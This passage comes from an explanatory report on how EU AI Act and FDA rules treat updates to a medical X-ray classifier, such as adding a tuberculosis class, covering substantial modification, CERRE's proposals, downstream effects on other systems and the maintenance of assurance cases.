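The X-ray classifier could easily create such a loop. Before the update, it can only label tuberculosis cases as healthy or pneumonia. If a busy radiologist accepts a "pneumonia" result and the hospital saves it as a label, some of the stored pneumonia exemplars will show tuberculosis. Replay would then train the new version to confuse the two diseases. The company should have experts check the old exemplars for tuberculosis before it uses them.

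Article 72 requires the provider to monitor a high-risk system throughout its lifetime. The provider must follow a written plan to collect and analyse performance data and check that the system still complies. Where relevant, the analysis must cover how the system interacts with other AI systems. This duty continues after the system passes its first conformity assessment, even if it stays within a plan.

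#### When the rules apply

Article 113 of the act originally started the high-risk rules on 2 August 2026 for the listed purposes and on 2 August 2027 for products and their safety components. The law firm Arthur Cox gives the amended dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and 2 August 2028 for systems covered by product safety laws, but its article predates the final adoption of the amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that the amendment took effect on 27 July.

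A diagnostic classifier that needs an outside assessment as a medical device would normally fall under the later date. Until then, the EU's separate rules for medical devices still limit how the company can change its product.

The Commission's guidance is also late. The Commission missed a February deadline and opened a consultation on draft guidelines on 19 May 2026, according to Duball (2026) in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) cover only whether a system is high-risk, and leave the requirements and obligations to later guidelines. None of this guidance is binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively. According to CERRE, the guidelines on substantial modification were still in development in June 2026.

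### CERRE's proposal for drawing the line

Until those guidelines appear, companies have little guidance on updates that are neither trivial nor drastic. CERRE gives the example of software that ranks applicants for jobs in shops. An employer that starts using it to assess existing staff for promotion, adds attendance records and introduces video analysis has probably made a substantial modification. The case is less clear if the employer only retrains the model on the last twelve months of applications and its accuracy shifts slightly between demographic groups. The employer could also change the ranking a great deal by adjusting the scoring weights without changing the model.

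CERRE proposes that the guidelines include criteria for a substantial change, such as whether it adds functions with new or greater risks, or significantly affects accuracy, bias or robustness. It also proposes a typology of changes to the model, the surrounding system, the safeguards and the human oversight, and lists of examples that do and don't count as substantial. CERRE points to EU guidance on medical devices, which already pairs such examples with a flowchart, and to the draft guidance on cybersecurity, where one criterion is whether a software update brings risks that the original assessment didn't anticipate.

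Examples would help companies more than general criteria, because "significantly" is vague. A two-percentage-point fall in sensitivity might be insignificant for a rare, mild condition but unacceptable for tuberculosis. CERRE suggests numerical thresholds where feasible, as long as they don't favour a particular technology. A classifier's thresholds would need to apply to each class.

This is one position in a debate that affects large companies. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the CERRE members that provided support or input for the series, though CERRE says the members aren't responsible for the content. CERRE's concern about burdening companies with repeated assessments is reasonable, but setting the threshold for reassessment too high puts patients at risk.

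#### An approved update can disturb another system

CERRE's hospital example shows a weakness in judging each product separately. One program estimates a patient's risk before surgery. A second uses the estimate to advise on anaesthetic doses, and a third uses it to set how readily it raises an alarm on the ward. The first program's provider retrains it on data from newer patients under a plan declared in advance. The update is probably not a substantial modification, but the other two programs now receive scores they were not validated on.

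Adding a class could cause the same problem even if the old logits don't change. Suppose a new tuberculosis class takes enough probability to lower pneumonia from 88% to 67% for one X-ray. The diagnosis is still pneumonia, but a hospital program that prioritizes cases above 80% would no longer prioritize this patient. The company can prevent this only if it knows which programs use its probabilities, and CERRE asks how the law should divide responsibility between the companies involved.

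### Adding tuberculosis under both sets of rules

For the X-ray classifier, the answer depends on what the company wrote in its original application.

| Change | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on more pneumonia X-rays, as planned | No new submission | Not a substantial modification |
| Adding tuberculosis without having planned it | New submission | Almost certainly a substantial modification |
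| Adding tuberculosis as planned | Probably still a new submission | Unclear |

If the change was not foreseen, the FDA's pneumothorax example practically settles how US rules apply. In the EU, an unplanned new diagnosis would probably meet both tests for a substantial modification, because it expands the product's intended purpose and can lower accuracy on pneumonia enough to affect compliance.

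In the United States, adding tuberculosis would probably change the indications for use, even if the company had planned for it. The company can ask the FDA for feedback on a proposed plan before applying, but it shouldn't count on an exception. In the EU, whether the intended purpose changes depends largely on how it was originally worded. "Detects pneumonia" clearly doesn't cover tuberculosis, but "helps radiologists identify lung infections" might.

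CERRE notes that providers can choose how broadly to define the first conformity assessment, but a company needs evidence for everything the definition covers. To plan for tuberculosis, the company would have to set limits for a class that the model hasn't learned, and for the harm that learning it may do to performance on the other classes. Results from earlier updates are weak evidence for such limits, since forgetting varies with the new class and the order in which classes arrive.

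A new FDA submission should summarise any changes the company has already made under its plan. The FDA doesn't intend to review their adequacy again, but it needs to know how the current version of the system performs. The company must also support the new diagnosis with test data and submit any revised plan.

In the EU, the company needs a new conformity assessment. The Commission's *Blue Guide* on product rules says that a manufacturer doesn't have to repeat tests of aspects the modification hasn't affected. But when a classifier gains a new class, few results on accuracy are safe to reuse. Adding tuberculosis can change the probability of every old class, because the probabilities must add up to one. The company should therefore repeat the tests for pneumonia and healthy lungs, for each important group of patients, and for calibration. Tests of the software that displays the X-rays may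 still be valid.

The evidence should include at least the number of pneumonia cases the new version misclassifies as tuberculosis and the number of tuberculosis cases it misclassifies as pneumonia or healthy.

If a hospital, rather than the company, adds a class to a high-risk classifier using its own scans, and the result is a substantial modification, Article 25 makes the hospital the provider of the new system. The hospital then has to arrange the conformity assessment itself. Meeting these obligations may be difficult even when a tool makes it easy to add a class from a handful of images.

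The sorting plant's camera isn't a medical device, so the FDA doesn't regulate it. In the EU, it would probably count as high-risk only if it were a safety component of a product that needs an outside assessment. A plant that uses the camera to prevent fires should check whether the camera meets that definition.

### Assurance cases that change with the evidence

When an update changes the evidence, the company has to work out which of its safety claims still hold. An assurance case makes this easier by connecting each claim to its evidence. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) defines an assurance case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that shows that a claim is true. The main claim in this framework is that an AI system will achieve its intended outcomes within its defined scope, without unacceptable risks, throughout its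 life.

For the X-ray classifier, one part of the argument might run as follows:

1. The classifier is safe to use for sorting X-rays in the hospital's emergency department.
2. This is partly because it finds at least 90% of pneumonia cases.
3. The evidence is a test of version 1 on 1,000 pneumonia X-rays from three other hospitals.
4. The argument assumes that the emergency department uses similar X-ray machines.

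After the update adds tuberculosis, the test in step 3 applies to a model that is no longer in use. Step 2 may still be true, but it has to be treated as unproven for version 2 until the company repeats the test. If the hospital buys a new type of X-ray machine, the assumption in step 4 fails even though the model hasn't changed.

Kapusta and colleagues, who work at the US Department of Defense and two research organisations, propose a process with three phases: preparing for assurance, establishing it and maintaining it. An assurance plan describes in advance how the developer will do this. They argue that any declaration of assurance must depend on continued checks, because updates or new conditions can change how a system performs. Their paper offers a framework and definitions, so it doesn't show that systems managed this way have fewer accidents.

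#### Updating the argument automatically

Revising these arguments by hand is slow and easy to get wrong. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) describes a software tool that automates part of this work. The example is a robot that patrols four points in a nuclear storage facility and measures radiation. It has to follow a fixed route, avoid forbidden areas and stop if its battery runs low. At one radiation threshold it slows down, and at a higher one it halts and waits for someone to retrieve it.

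The researchers used two verification programs, one to check that the robot's design follows its rules and one to calculate probabilities, such as the chance that a mission succeeds. When the required properties or results in the second program change, the tool rebuilds the corresponding part of the assurance case. Engineers still have to link changes from the first program by hand.

The work on the robot covers assurance during design. For assurance during use, Abeywickrama and colleagues propose monitors that reopen a claim when an assumption fails or when confidence in the claim drops below a threshold such as 0.95. After an update, developers would proceed in four steps:

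1. Collect the changes to the model, the monitoring logs and any incident reports.
2. Use the links between claims and evidence to classify each affected claim as valid, invalid or uncertain.
3. Decide which evidence to renew first, according to its cost and its importance for safety.
4. Repeat the proof, simulation or manual review, then record the new evidence and the new version number.

The X-ray company could use the same procedure without special software, but in step 2 it would have to mark nearly every claim about accuracy as uncertain. The method would also be harder to apply to a classifier than the robot example suggests, because nobody can write an exact rule for what tuberculosis looks like, as they can for a route or a set of thresholds. And a tool that rebuilds the argument can't determine whether the test images were good enough. If none of them show a patient with both pneumonia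 and tuberculosis, the updated argument will have the same gap as the old one.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) sets out a research agenda for vehicles, drones and robots that rely on large pretrained models. It suggests giving each learned component a written contract that states the conditions the component needs and the properties its outputs should have. The X-ray classifier's contract might list the permitted machines, a maximum calibration error and a requirement to report "unknown" when an image fits no class. Developers would keep a contract for each version of the model and revise it whenever the model, the training data or the conditions of use change.

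Under such a contract, the hospital would have been warned that a 67% probability no longer meant the same thing. But Zheng and colleagues present it as a direction for research, and they list certification over a system's whole life as an unsolved problem.
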